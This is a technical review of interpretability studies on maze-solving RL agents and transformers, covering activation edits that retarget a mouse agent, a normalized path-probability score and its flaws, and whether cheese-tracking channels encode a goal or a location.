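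In another variant, the team replaced all 256 activations in channel 55. They set the activation at the target location to a high positive value and the rest to −0.2, the channel's usual value away from the cheese. This redirected the mouse about as well as changing one activation. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the positive values there. This suggests that the exact pattern of negative values matters little. A later paper on an agent with several goals, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, redirected the agent by adding one constant across a whole channel.

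The team points out that the edits could easily have failed. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so the network might have used the cheese's position to work out where the corner was. In that case, an edit that put the cheese on the left in channel 55 while channel 88 still had it on the right could have badly damaged the mouse's ability to get through a maze, but the redirected mice kept that ability.

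### Where the edits worked

In seed 0, the single-activation edit worked reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well for those in the bottom half. The team thought the same was true in other mazes but had not yet measured it. They also posted results from the first three random mazes they tried with the eleven-channel edit. The mouse barely responded in seed 45,874 but seemed easier to control in seed 72,660, a larger maze.

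A commenter asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes while the cheese stayed near the top-right corner. A team member guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with edits to about eleven activations, or 0.03% of the layer, but nobody had run the statistics. The team member thought that also subtracting the cheese vector might raise these rates. If the guesses are about right, neither corner reaches the 75% success rate in the forecasting question Turner had put to readers.

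If the mouse really is much easier to send to the top left than to the bottom right, the asymmetry must come from the network, because the mazes are symmetric on average. Kruskal's algorithm treats horizontal and vertical walls alike, so flipping a maze about the diagonal from the start to the top-right corner produces an equally likely maze with the top left and bottom right swapped. Averaged over many mazes, the two corners are therefore equally far from the start and from the mouse's usual route.

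The October paper shows three mazes in which the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the place marked by the edit, and one in which it did not. Mini and colleagues also applied the edits from these examples to other mazes of the same size. When the target was far from the mouse's usual route to the top right, the mouse often went to the top right anyway. In some mazes, the most probable path did not change.

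### Deriving the score

These examples cannot show how well the edit works across a whole maze. For that, Mini and colleagues needed a score for every possible target, and they based it on the shortest path. Suppose the path from the start s₀ to the target sₙ has n steps, and let aᵢ be the move it requires on square sᵢ. Because the agent has no memory, the chance that it walks the whole path without a single deviation is the product

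$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)=\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots\pi(a_{n-1}\mid s_{n-1}).$$

This number is hard to compare between targets because it shrinks with every added step. A mouse that makes the correct move 90% of the time has a 35% chance of walking ten steps perfectly, but only a 1.5% chance of walking forty. Taking the nth root corrects for this and gives the normalized path probability:

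$$P_{\text{path}}(s_n\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

If every step has probability p, the product is pⁿ and the score is p, whatever the length of the path. The mouse in the example scores 0.9 on both paths. When the probabilities differ, the score is their geometric mean. Its logarithm is the ordinary average of the steps' logarithms:

$$\ln P_{\text{path}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

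When the target is the start square, there is no path to walk, and the team uses the probability that the mouse stands still.

The score works only because a loop-free maze has a single shortest path to each target. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), the post that announced the paper, describes the score as only a rough measure of how likely the mouse is to visit a square.

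### What to compare the score with

Mini and colleagues calculated the score in the first 100 mazes, taking each free square in turn as the target. They removed the cheese to reduce variance, so only the individual examples provide evidence of how well an edit competes with visible cheese elsewhere in the maze.

For comparison, the team measured the unedited network in the same cheese-free mazes, which shows how much of the score the mouse would get without any edit. They also measured the unedited network with real cheese on the target square, which shows how strongly cheese, the usual goal object, attracts the mouse there. An optimal agent always scores 1, so they did not need to measure one.

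Arithmetic gives two more reference points. A mouse that chooses among its five possible moves with equal probability scores 0.20 for every target, including the start square. An optimal agent for the top-right corner scores 1 for every square on its route except the start, where it never stands still, and 0 for every square off the route. In the 7×7 maze, it succeeds for 12 of 31 squares, an average of 0.39. A mouse can therefore get a respectable average without being redirected, because its usual route passes through many of the targets.

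For this reason, an edit's score says more when set beside the two measured conditions. One could express the edit's effect as a share of what real cheese achieves:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P_{\text{edit}}-P_{\text{unedited}}}{P_{\text{cheese}}-P_{\text{unedited}}}.$$

If the unedited mouse scored 0.40 for some target, the edited mouse 0.65 and the mouse with real cheese 0.80, the edit would have achieved 62.5% of the possible gain. Mini and colleagues do not calculate this share. They compare the conditions with heatmaps that color each square by the score for reaching it.

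### The results

On 13×13 mazes, the average score over all free squares was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all eleven channels. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits.

The number of edited channels seems to matter more than the total size of the edit. The values in the seven-channel edit have the largest sum, 16.1, but it scored below the eleven-channel edit, whose values sum to 11. Mini and colleagues also found that editing more channels worked better than editing one channel more strongly.

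The improvement from 0.647 to 0.695 may be based on only a few mazes. Maze sizes are odd numbers from 3 to 25, so if they are about equally common, only about eight of the first 100 mazes are 13×13. Seed 0, on which the team tuned the +5.5, appears to be one of them. The team tested both edits on the same targets, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either average.

All three edits scored lower in larger mazes. The team had the opposite impression in March, when the larger maze among their three examples seemed easier to control. Taking the nth root removes the direct effect of longer paths. But larger mazes also have more squares far from the route to the corner, and those squares were harder targets in mazes of any size.

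### What an average of 0.647 means

A mouse with a 0.647 chance of making the correct move at each step would walk a ten-step path perfectly only 1.3% of the time, since 0.647¹⁰ is about 0.013, so a score of 0.647 does not mean a success rate of about 65%. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would walk the path perfectly 2.6% of the time. This small increase in the score therefore doubles the chance of a perfect ten-step walk and about quadruples the chance of a perfect twenty-step walk.

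The real rate of perfect walks could be much higher, because 0.647 is an average over many targets. Suppose all paths had ten steps, and half of the targets scored 0.95 and the other half 0.344. The average would still be 0.647, but the mouse would walk perfectly to the easier targets 60% of the time and almost never to the others, for an average of 30%. For a given average score, the rate of perfect walks is lowest when every target scores the same. So we can't tell from the published average alone whether the edit works weakly everywhere or very well for half of the maze. The heatmaps suggest that the uneven case is closer, because the scores vary greatly from square to square.

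A perfect walk is also a stricter standard than most people would use for successful retargeting, since a mouse that pauses once on its way to the target still gets there. If a mouse in a ten-step corridor steps forward with probability 0.647 and otherwise stands still, it has a 1.3% chance of arriving in exactly ten steps, but a more than 99.9% chance of arriving within thirty. If each wrong move instead took it into a side branch where it stayed, it would arrive only 1.3% of the time. The score is 0.647 in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct move.

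### Forks and arrivals

Most squares in a corridor offer no real choice, since the mouse can only go on, turn back or wait. Where it ends up depends mainly on what it does at the forks. The score weights every step equally, so many correct steps in corridors can hide a wrong turn at a fork.

The next table compares two invented policies on a 20-step path with one fork. Under both, the mouse never returns from the wrong branch, and all its mistakes elsewhere are pauses.

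| Probability of the correct move | Normalized path probability | Chance of a perfect walk | Score at the fork alone | Chance of ever arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 19 steps, 0.05 at the fork | 0.82 | 1.9% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.80 on all 20 steps | 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.80 | 80% |

The first policy gets the higher score although it almost always goes to the wrong place. On a longer path, the failure lowers the score even less. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the correct move at the fork and a 0.95 chance on each of the other 39 steps still scores 0.80 on a 40-step path.

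This situation is common in the team's data because every square next to the route to the corner produces it. If the target is one step off that route, a mouse that heads for the corner regardless of the target makes 19 correct moves even if the edit has no effect, and fails only at the last. The problem is smaller for targets deep inside a side branch, because such a mouse would tend to turn back at every square of the branch, and each of those steps would lower its score.

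Mini and colleagues had scored the steering vectors only on the move at the decision square. One could do the same for any target off the corner route by finding the last square shared by the routes to the target and the corner, then recording the probability of the correct move there. This would immediately identify the first policy in the table. It would also usefully exclude targets on the corner route, since a mouse that passes through one on its way to the corner provides no evidence of retargeting.

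But scoring a single fork can also overstate the mouse's success. In the 7×7 maze, a mouse heading for (2,0) must turn right at (2,2), then left at (4,0). A mouse that turned right both times would end up in the far part of the branch, at (6,2), but would still count as a success if scored only at (2,2). Multiplying the probabilities of the correct turns at all the forks on the path would catch this error. A mouse with a 0.9 chance of turning correctly at (2,2) and a 0.5 chance at (4,0) would score 0.45.

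The most direct measure is the chance that the mouse reaches the target within a fixed number of steps, T. The table P of step probabilities from the previous section is enough to calculate it. Let h_T(s) be the chance of reaching the target from square s within T steps. It equals 1 on the target, and h₀ is 0 on every other square. For those other squares,

$$h_T(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s\to s')\,h_{T-1}(s').$$

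The step limit has to be fairly tight, perhaps twice the length of the shortest path, because with enough time the mouse would reach every square and any edit would look successful. The unedited mouse needs the same limit, since it will reach some targets anyway.

Arrival rates take more computation than path scores because they require the edited network's probabilities on every free square for every target, rather than only on the squares along each path. A full 13×13 maze has 97 free squares, so each type of edit takes 97 × 97 = 9,409 forward passes per maze. This is still modest for a network of this size.

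Neither measure shows whether the mouse stays at the target. A redirected mouse should stop there or hover around it, since a maze without cheese has no other endpoint. If it passes through and continues to the corner, it has not adopted the target as its destination. A researcher could check this by following the mouse's probabilities for another twenty or thirty steps.

### Why distant targets score lower

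Mini and colleagues measured each target's distance in steps from the top-right path, their name for the shortest path from the start to the top-right corner. For the seven-channel edit, they averaged the scores of all targets at each distance over the 100 mazes. The average fell from about 0.9 for targets on the path to below 0.3 at 25 steps, then leveled off around 0.2. The numbers are geometric means, not rates of arrival, though the team describes the decline as a fall in the probability of successful retargeting.

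Some of this fall would occur even if the edit worked equally well everywhere. The squares (6,4) and (2,0) in the 7×7 maze are both ten steps from the start. The path to (6,4) shares its first eight steps with the route to the corner, while the path to (2,0) shares only four. Suppose the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.95 on the shared steps. On the other steps, the probability is 0.05 without an edit and 0.60 with one.

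| Target | Steps off the corner route | Unedited score | Edited score | Edited ÷ unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,4) | 2 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| (2,0) | 6 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 4.4 |

The edit has the same strength on every step off the route. The edited score is lower for the more distant target because fewer of the steps to it are on the route, where the agent doesn't need the edit, but the ratio in the last column rises with distance.

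Mini and colleagues calculated this ratio for their own data to control for the unedited mouse's habits. It averaged above 1 at every distance, so the edit generally helped, even for remote targets. But the ratio was highest for targets near the top-right path and declined farther away, whereas an edit of constant strength should have produced a rising ratio. This is better evidence than the raw scores that the edit influences the mouse less when the target is remote.

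Distance may not be the whole cause. Small mazes contain no distant squares, so the averages for long distances come only from large mazes, where the edits scored lower overall. Mini and colleagues attribute the greater scatter at long distances partly to the shortage of data there. They could have separated the effects of distance and maze size by plotting the ratio against distance for each maze size.

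Real cheese also attracts the agent less when it is far from the corner, so an edit that imitated it perfectly would fail at many remote targets too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to a direction of travel. Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is inside the 5×5 corner region, but they often point the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. Later layers may therefore disregard a remote location that a researcher has marked correctly halfway through the network.

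### Are there more cheese channels?

Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than even the eleven-channel edit, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. They argue that if the network tracked cheese only through the eleven channels and the circuits connected to them, the edits would probably have worked as well as real cheese.

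Everything that later layers receive passes through this layer's 128 channels. Any difference in effect between real cheese and the edit must therefore come from the 117 channels that the team left alone, or from edited values in the other eleven that differ from those real cheese would have produced.

Let S be the average score. Write E_t for the activations of the eleven channels with real cheese on the target, and Ê for the hand-edited ones. Write O_t for the other 117 channels with real cheese on the target, and O_∅ for the same channels with no cheese in the maze. The gap that the team observed is

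$$S(E_t,O_t)-S(\hat E,O_\varnothing)=\big[S(E_t,O_t)-S(E_t,O_\varnothing)\big]+\big[S(E_t,O_\varnothing)-S(\hat E,O_\varnothing)\big].$$

The first bracket is the loss from having no cheese signal in the other channels. The second is the loss from imitating the cheese badly in the eleven channels. The team's conclusion requires the first bracket to be positive, but they measured only the sum.

The edit was probably a poor imitation of real cheese. It set the same value, +1.0, in all eleven channels, even though channel 42 affects the mouse quite differently from channels 55 and 88. It changed one activation per channel, whereas real cheese changes a cluster, and it could not distinguish neighboring squares that share an activation. Tuning the edit's size would not have fixed any of these problems. However, the edit to channel 55 was about nine times stronger than the natural signal. If the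 eleven channels had lacked only a strong enough signal, the edit might have worked better than real cheese, but it did not.

The conclusion is probably still partly right. The team chose the channels by eye and may have missed some, and the score rose when they edited eleven channels instead of one. But the rise doesn't show how much editing more than eleven would add.

A swap like those in the previous section would show how much of the gap comes from the hand-made edit and how much from leaving out the other 117 channels. On each square of the path, a researcher would run the network on the maze with real cheese at the target, then copy only the eleven channels into a forward pass on the same maze without cheese. The eleven channels would then have their natural values for that target, mouse position and wall layout. If the score matched the one for real cheese, the hand-made edit would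 be responsible for the whole gap and the other 117 channels would not be needed. If the score still fell short, the remaining difference would measure how much those 117 channels contribute.

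## 2023 to 2024: does a cheese-tracking channel hold a goal or only a location?

When an edit to channel 55 sends the mouse to a new square, later layers must be using the mark in that channel. The mark could mean that the cheese is there, or that the mouse should go there. In the March 2023 post, Mini and colleagues called the cheese-tracking channels a "motivational API", after the interfaces that let programmers control software. But their summary of the resampling experiment described the same channels as inputs that pass the cheese's position to goal-related circuits.

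### The objection and the replies

A commenter asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese in the picture moves the channel's positive activations. A belief about the cheese's position should change when the cheese moves, while a desire for cheese should stay the same.

Turner replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. He defined that motivation as the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some area of the maze, where the area depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He added that every motivation must be made of steps that are not motivational in themselves, so anyone who looks at one step alone will wonder where the real motivation is. This is a fair point about reduction, but his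 definition is so broad that it would also cover early layers that only detect the cheese's color.

Grietzer gave a different reason. Several channels mark the cheese, and they seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He described each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these conditional pursuits. The team's evidence included the unusual effect of editing channel 42. Mini had also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

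In a follow-up, a commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler steps but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent. If an agent is putting red balls in a blue basket, changing its belief about where the basket is might change where it carries the balls, but would not make it pet cats instead. The more complicated the agent's plans, the harder it becomes to predict what a false belief will make it do. The commenter reserved the word "values" for parts of an agent that would allow such control if modified, such as a utility function, which scores possible outcomes. Turner agreed that belief edits would not scale in this way, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured and in new steering techniques.

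### When the two views predict different things

Some of this disagreement is about words, but there is also a factual question. Let b(x) be the strength of the network's signal that there is cheese on square x, and let w be how strongly cheese attracts the mouse in the current situation. In a simplified model, the pull toward x is

$$g(x)=w\,b(x).$$

A channel that holds a location carries b, and later layers apply w, whereas a channel that holds a goal carries g. As long as w stays the same, b and g differ only by a constant factor, so an experiment has to change w, not just move the mark, to tell them apart.

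| Situation | If the channel holds a location | If the channel holds a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse ignores visible cheese | The cheese keeps its full mark | The mark is weak or missing |
| A researcher marks a remote square | The pull is as weak as that of real cheese there | The pull is strong, if later layers can find the route |
| Cheese stops bringing reward and the agent adapts | The mark stays on the cheese | The mark moves to the new target |

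Most of the 2023 results fit both views. Swapping in activations from another maze, editing one activation and subtracting the cheese vector each changed both the signal for the cheese's position and the pull toward it. The lower retargeting scores for remote squares fit the location view slightly better, but they might also have occurred because later layers were worse at computing routes to those squares.

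Grietzer's observation also does not show whether channel 42 holds a goal or only a location. If each channel i has its own weight, the total pull is the sum of the terms wᵢbᵢ(x). Channel 42 could then encode only a location, and its unusual effect would come from later layers that respond to it only in certain parts of the maze.

The network's architecture gives a stronger reason to favor the location view, at least in large mazes. If the network uses the usual 3×3 windows, an activation at the halfway layer depends only on the part of the image within about nine maze squares in each direction. In a 25×25 maze with the cheese at (12,4) and the mouse at (0,0), the activation at the cheese therefore cannot depend on the mouse's position or on the top-right corner, which is 20 rows above the cheese. Yet in the regressions, the cheese's distance from that corner strongly affects whether the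 mouse goes for it, so later layers must take this distance into account.

The argument fails in small mazes, where a single patch can cover the mouse, the cheese and the corner. In those mazes, channel 55 could in principle encode the cheese's pull on the mouse as well as the cheese's position.

### Directions in the last convolutional layer

Jan Betley's July 2023 study, which found channel 121, shows what the network has computed by the end of its convolutional layers. High values in channel 121 go with moving up, and high values in channel 73 go with moving right. These high values appear only around the mouse, unlike the marks in channel 55, so Betley ignored their positions and added up all the activations in each channel.

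Betley compared each channel with the direction of the one correct route to the cheese. He used 2,000 random 25×25 mazes, half with the cheese in the 5×5 corner region and half with it elsewhere, and placed the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. When the cheese was in the corner region and the sum in channel 121 was above 30, the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. A high sum was a much less reliable sign of this when the cheese was elsewhere.

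Betley then placed the mouse on decision squares and kept only mazes in which the channel's sum exceeded 30. The results for channel 73 were:

| Position of the cheese | Mouse goes right | Route to the cheese leads right | Route to the corner leads right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the corner region | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Outside the corner region | 98% | 33% | 67% |

The mouse followed the channel equally often in both groups, but when the cheese was outside the corner region, the channel usually gave the direction of the corner. Channel 121 behaved similarly, and the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases. So the last layers use these channels as they did in training, and the error is already present in the channels' values. Betley warned that some of the difference between the groups may come from distance, because decision squares tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner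 when the cheese is in the corner region.

The first row of the table also shows that channel 73 does not always give the direction of the corner. At decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the channel nearly always gave the direction of the cheese when the cheese was in the corner region. The same channel can therefore give the direction of either the cheese or the corner, depending on where the cheese is.

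The zeroing experiment showed that channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, but no single channel decides the direction. When Betley zeroed sixteen important channels in one of his first mazes, the arrows changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

Together with the cheese-tracking channels, these results suggest that the corner starts to outweigh the cheese after the halfway layer and no later than the last convolutional layer. At the halfway layer, channel 55 still marks cheese that lies far from the corner, but the direction channels in the last convolutional layer often lead the mouse to the corner instead. The attraction to the corner may first arise earlier. Adding the top-right vector at the halfway layer drew the mouse to the corner, so that layer already carries information that can strengthen the attraction.

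Betley guessed that the agent first learned to go to the top right, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training ended before it fully stopped heading for the top right. One could test this by repeating his comparison on copies of the network saved during training. If he is right, the direction channels in the early copies should lead to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere in the corner region.

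### Does the signal persist when the mouse ignores the cheese?

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a September 2024 post, comes closest to testing the first prediction in the table of views. Its author removed all the walls from a 15×15 maze and mapped the mouse's moves with and without cheese. The cheese changed the moves on nearby squares but had little effect on those farther away. The author then trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a known fact from a network's activations, to detect whether the maze contained cheese. The training data covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions.

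Probes were perfect at most layers even when the mouse was too far away to react to the cheese, and accuracy fell only to about 90% at the network's output. The author had expected probes on later layers to fail in those cases. An accurate probe needed more than 100 activations after the first residual block, more than 50 after the second, and only one at the halfway layer, which contains channel 55. One activation can be enough because a 15×15 maze is only about 38 pixels wide. If the game centers the maze as usual, the patch for an activation near the middle covers the whole maze.

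These probes answer only yes or no, so they could stay perfect even if the cheese signal became ten times weaker. The post also measured the size of the signal. At a layer with n activations and the mouse on square s, it is

$$\frac{\lVert A(c,s)-A(\varnothing,s)\rVert}{\sqrt n},$$

where A(c,s) are the activations with cheese and A(∅,s) those without it. The author fixed the cheese at the bottom left and moved the mouse away along the diagonal. Up to and including the halfway layer, the signal hardly changed. It began to depend on the mouse's position in the third of the network's three main blocks, where it was stronger with the mouse nearby and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

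One would expect this pattern if the halfway layer holds a location and later layers determine how much it matters. But the measure covers a whole layer, so the signal in channel 55 could still change while other channels offset the change. The author also says the study found correlations and did not establish causes.

The missing walls are another limitation because they give the mouse 40,116,600 equally short routes from one corner of the maze to the opposite one, which leaves no single correct path to score it against. The network had never trained on anything similar, and in the middle of an empty maze without cheese it showed no clear preference for the top right. The author thought the results supported the claim that straight-line distance matters in addition to path length. But the two rise together along a diagonal, where moving four squares adds 8 steps to the path and 5.7 squares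 to the straight-line distance. Moving the mouse eight squares along a row would have kept the path distance at 8 and raised the straight-line distance to 8, which would have helped to separate their effects.

The signal depended most strongly on distance in the fully connected layer near the end of the network. This layer also feeds the critic, so its reaction to nearby cheese may reflect an estimate of future reward more than a choice of move. Such estimates can be hard to find in the part of a network that chooses moves. In Pong agents, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues found them there only with probes trained on the critic's output (*Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, 2024).

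### Which objects the network keeps track of

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese (2023) used probes to test which objects a network tracks. He defined an objective as the criterion an agent uses to select actions that lead to its target. An agent that seeks cheese needs information about the cheese's position, so he expected that position to be easier to read from the agent's later layers than the position of an irrelevant object.

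He used probes to locate the cheese in a cheese-seeking network, a network that went to the top-right corner and an untrained network. In the middle and later layers, the probes were most accurate in the cheese-seeking network. He then put both cheese and a red gem at random positions in each maze. In the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network, probes located the cheese and the mouse well, but they located the gem only about as well as in an untrained network. The gem was harder to locate than the cheese in the image itself, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the mouse was harder still and probes on later layers located it easily.

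The experiment suggests that training makes a network keep the positions that help it get reward. This does not settle whether the network represents a goal or only a location, because an agent also needs accurate beliefs about the things it pursues. Colognese acknowledged that his method could not distinguish an objective from the agent's other information about the world. It also could not distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it, since both require knowing where the cheese is. And it could not detect the goal of going to the top right, because probes found that location in all the networks.

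A commenter corrected his claim that probes measure mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image it was computed from:

$$I(\text{cheese position};\text{activations})\le I(\text{cheese position};\text{image}).$$

A higher probe score in a later layer therefore means that the position has become easier to read. Colognese added the correction to the post.

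### Evidence from single mazes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) used several visualization methods to examine a maze network from Langosco and colleagues. They found no individual channels in the first layer or the next block that responded specifically to the cheese. One of their explanations was that the network ignored the cheese because it had always appeared in much the same place during training.

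This cannot be the general explanation, because channel 55 in the halfway layer marks the cheese, and everything that reaches it has passed through the first layer. Trim and Grayston's own clustering tool, which grouped screen positions by the values of all the channels together, also found some groups in the first layer that corresponded to cheese. Early layers therefore seem to represent the cheese through combinations of channels, which would explain why the probes in the 2024 post needed so many activations there.

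In another early layer, the groups connected with the mouse seemed to spread into nearby corridors. Trim and Grayston described the pattern as fuzzy but wondered whether the network was starting a flood fill, the step-by-step spreading that breadth-first search uses to number squares. With the usual 3×3 windows, an activation in that layer depends on only a 9×9-pixel patch of the image, about three and a half maze squares across. Any flood fill could have spread at most about two squares from the mouse, too little to find a route through most mazes.

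Trim and Grayston also tested the mouse in mazes they drew by hand. In a maze without cheese, it went up with more than 80% probability. The mouse might just have had a habit of going up, so they drew a maze in which going left brought it closer to its goal. It went left with 96% probability. In another maze, the mouse moved away from the cheese and toward the top right, and they suggested that the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese.

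An optimal agent would never make such a detour, but a trained agent might, so Trim and Grayston started the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The mouse went down with about 51% probability and left, toward the cheese, with less than 10%. This is evidence against the subgoal hypothesis, though it comes from only one maze.

Trim and Grayston's probabilities are exact for the pictures they used. But they used only a handful of mazes and gave no counts over random ones, so they did not measure how the result varies between mazes. Their behavioral results are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

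A further problem with their saliency maps is that a bright patch on the cheese would fit both the goal view and the location view. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and cheese could affect the output because the mouse seeks it, avoids it or uses it as a landmark.

### An experiment with two objects

To separate the views, a researcher needs to change whether the cheese is the mouse's goal without moving the cheese. The researcher could train a new network on mazes that contain both cheese and a gem, where the cheese gives the reward if the floor is brown and the gem gives it if the floor is blue. Both objects could appear anywhere in the maze, so going to the corner would not work. The floor covers much of the picture, so even an activation that depends on only a small patch of the picture could reflect the floor's color.

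After training, the researcher would look for channels at the halfway layer whose activations track the cheese on brown floors. On blue floors, a channel that represents the cheese's location should still track the cheese, while one that represents the current target should track the gem.

The 7×7 maze from the first section can also test what the mark does. The cheese is at (2,0), the gem is at (2,6) and the mouse is on the decision square at (2,2). The shortest path to the cheese starts to the right, and the shortest path to the gem starts to the left. The researcher then erases the mark at the cheese and puts one at (6,4), which the mouse can reach only by going up.

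| Floor color | Move without the edit | Move after the edit if the channel holds a location | Move after the edit if it holds a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, cheese rewarded | Right | Up | Up |
| Blue, gem rewarded | Left | Left | Up |

The views predict different results only on the blue floor, but the brown floor is a necessary control. If the edit failed on the brown floor, a move to the left on the blue floor could mean only that the edit was too weak. The researcher should repeat the test in several hundred mazes where the three targets lie in different branches, and follow the mouse beyond its first move. The result could also be mixed, since a channel could mark the cheese on both floors but more strongly when the cheese is worth reaching.

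A researcher could use the same network to test the follow-up comment's stricter idea of a value. They would copy selected activations from a blue-floor maze into a forward pass on a brown-floor maze, leaving out the channels that mark either object. If the mouse then went to the gem wherever it was, the researcher would have changed which object the mouse pursues without giving it a location.

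## 2023 to 2026: the same checks on transformers and on an agent with several goals

The networks described so far were convolutional, and most had a single object to find. Researchers have also compared other kinds of agents with known layouts and routes, including transformers that solve mazes written as text and an agent that must collect several objects in a fixed order.

### Maze-solving transformers

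Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, process sequences of tokens, which are small units of text. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as tokens. Each maze's text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, then the start and the target. The model continues the text with a route, one square at a time. The table shows how two of the models did on new 6×6 mazes without loops.

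| Share of routes that | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| End at the target | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| Never pass through a wall | 84.0% | 37.5% |
| Follow the shortest path exactly | 82.4% | 24.2% |

The smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, usually ended its route at the target but often went through walls to get there, which the endpoints alone don't show. The larger model had a similar problem on 7×7 mazes, where it reached the target 98.4% of the time but took the shortest path only 29.3% of the time.

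Ivanitskiy and colleagues then used linear probes to predict every wall of the maze from the activations at one token, the last before the route begins. In their best models, the probes were more than 90% accurate. Some of that accuracy is easy to reach because the outer walls are always there. In a full 6×6 maze without loops, guessing a wall on the border and an opening everywhere else would be right about 65% of the time. The walls became readable from the larger model's activations during the same part of training in which its routes improved most, but the researchers did not edit the encoded walls to test whether the model used them.

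In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues made such edits in two stronger models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one model, each connection between two squares had its own feature. The other also had a general feature shared by all connections.

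Spies and colleagues switched a connection's feature on or off and had the model generate a route. The edit succeeded if the route was correct for the maze with that connection added or removed. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted only those the model had solved before the edit. Switching connections on generally worked better than switching them off.

Adding a connection to a loop-free maze creates a loop and may open a shortcut, but removing one cuts the maze in two. The removal tests therefore used mazes that already had an extra connection to take away. The extra connection made the maze descriptions longer, and one of the two models couldn't solve these mazes even before the edit, so all of its removal tests failed. Switching on an extra connection inside the same model worked in 35% of cases.

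These edits are good evidence that the models use an internal map. They don't show how a model represents its goal, because the researchers changed the walls but not the target given in the text.

### An agent with three keys and a gem

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, tested an agent with several objects to pursue. Paul Colognese, who had used probes to find which objects a maze network tracked, collaborated on an early version. The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which it collects up to three keys to open matching locks and then takes a gem. It always needs the keys in the same order: blue, green, red.

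The network is a smaller version of the one in the maze studies, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. It was trained with PPO for about 800 million steps, on an unlimited supply of levels because a network this small did not learn the game from the usual few hundred. Its final average reward was 9.99 out of 10.

The rules of Heist determine the next target at every moment. But in an ordinary level, many other things change along with the target, including which locks are still closed, which keys are still in the picture and where the agent is. The author built two simpler mazes to separate the target from these other changes.

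The first maze is shaped like a T, with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked to the object once. At each step, the author recorded the network's activations for four versions of the picture, with the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem in the same place. The walls, the agent's position and the correct route were identical in all four, so any difference in the activations had to come from the object. Because the maze held only one object, it was also clear what the agent should be heading for.

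The second maze is a cross with no locks and a different object in each of its four arms. The agent can reach any object without passing another, so the first one it collects shows which one it chose. The crossing works like a decision square in Procgen Maze, but with four destinations instead of two.

The unmodified agent collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Only the gem brings reward and there were no locks in the way, so an optimal agent would have gone straight to the gem. In training the keys had locks to open, so collecting them in order coincided with heading for the gem, much as the cheese coincided with the corner in the maze experiments. The detour would also reduce the agent's discounted reward very little if it discounted the future as weakly as the maze agents did.

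### Shifting a whole layer

In the T-shaped maze, the author found no channels that responded only to one object. The same channels responded to all four, but their average activation was higher for some objects than for others. As the agent walked, a channel's activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in a later one, conv4a.

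The correlations alone don't show that the channels distinguish between objects, because the agent took the same steps in all four cases and any channel that responded to its position would produce four similar curves. The evidence that they do is the gap between the curves, which a correlation ignores. Even the gap could reflect only the objects' colors and shapes, so the author tried to change the agent's target by changing the level of the activations.

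The edit added the same number to every activation in a layer. The author tried a range of numbers in the cross-shaped maze.

| Layer | Number added | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem, 50% |

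These are the best results from many tries, so the percentages may be slightly inflated, but the change from 93% blue to 94% green is far too large for that to explain.

This edit is very different from a mark on one square. Suppose the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations aⱼ with weights wⱼ and adds a constant b. Adding c to every activation gives

$$\sum_j w_j(a_j+c)+b=\sum_j w_ja_j+\Big(b+c\sum_j w_j\Big).$$

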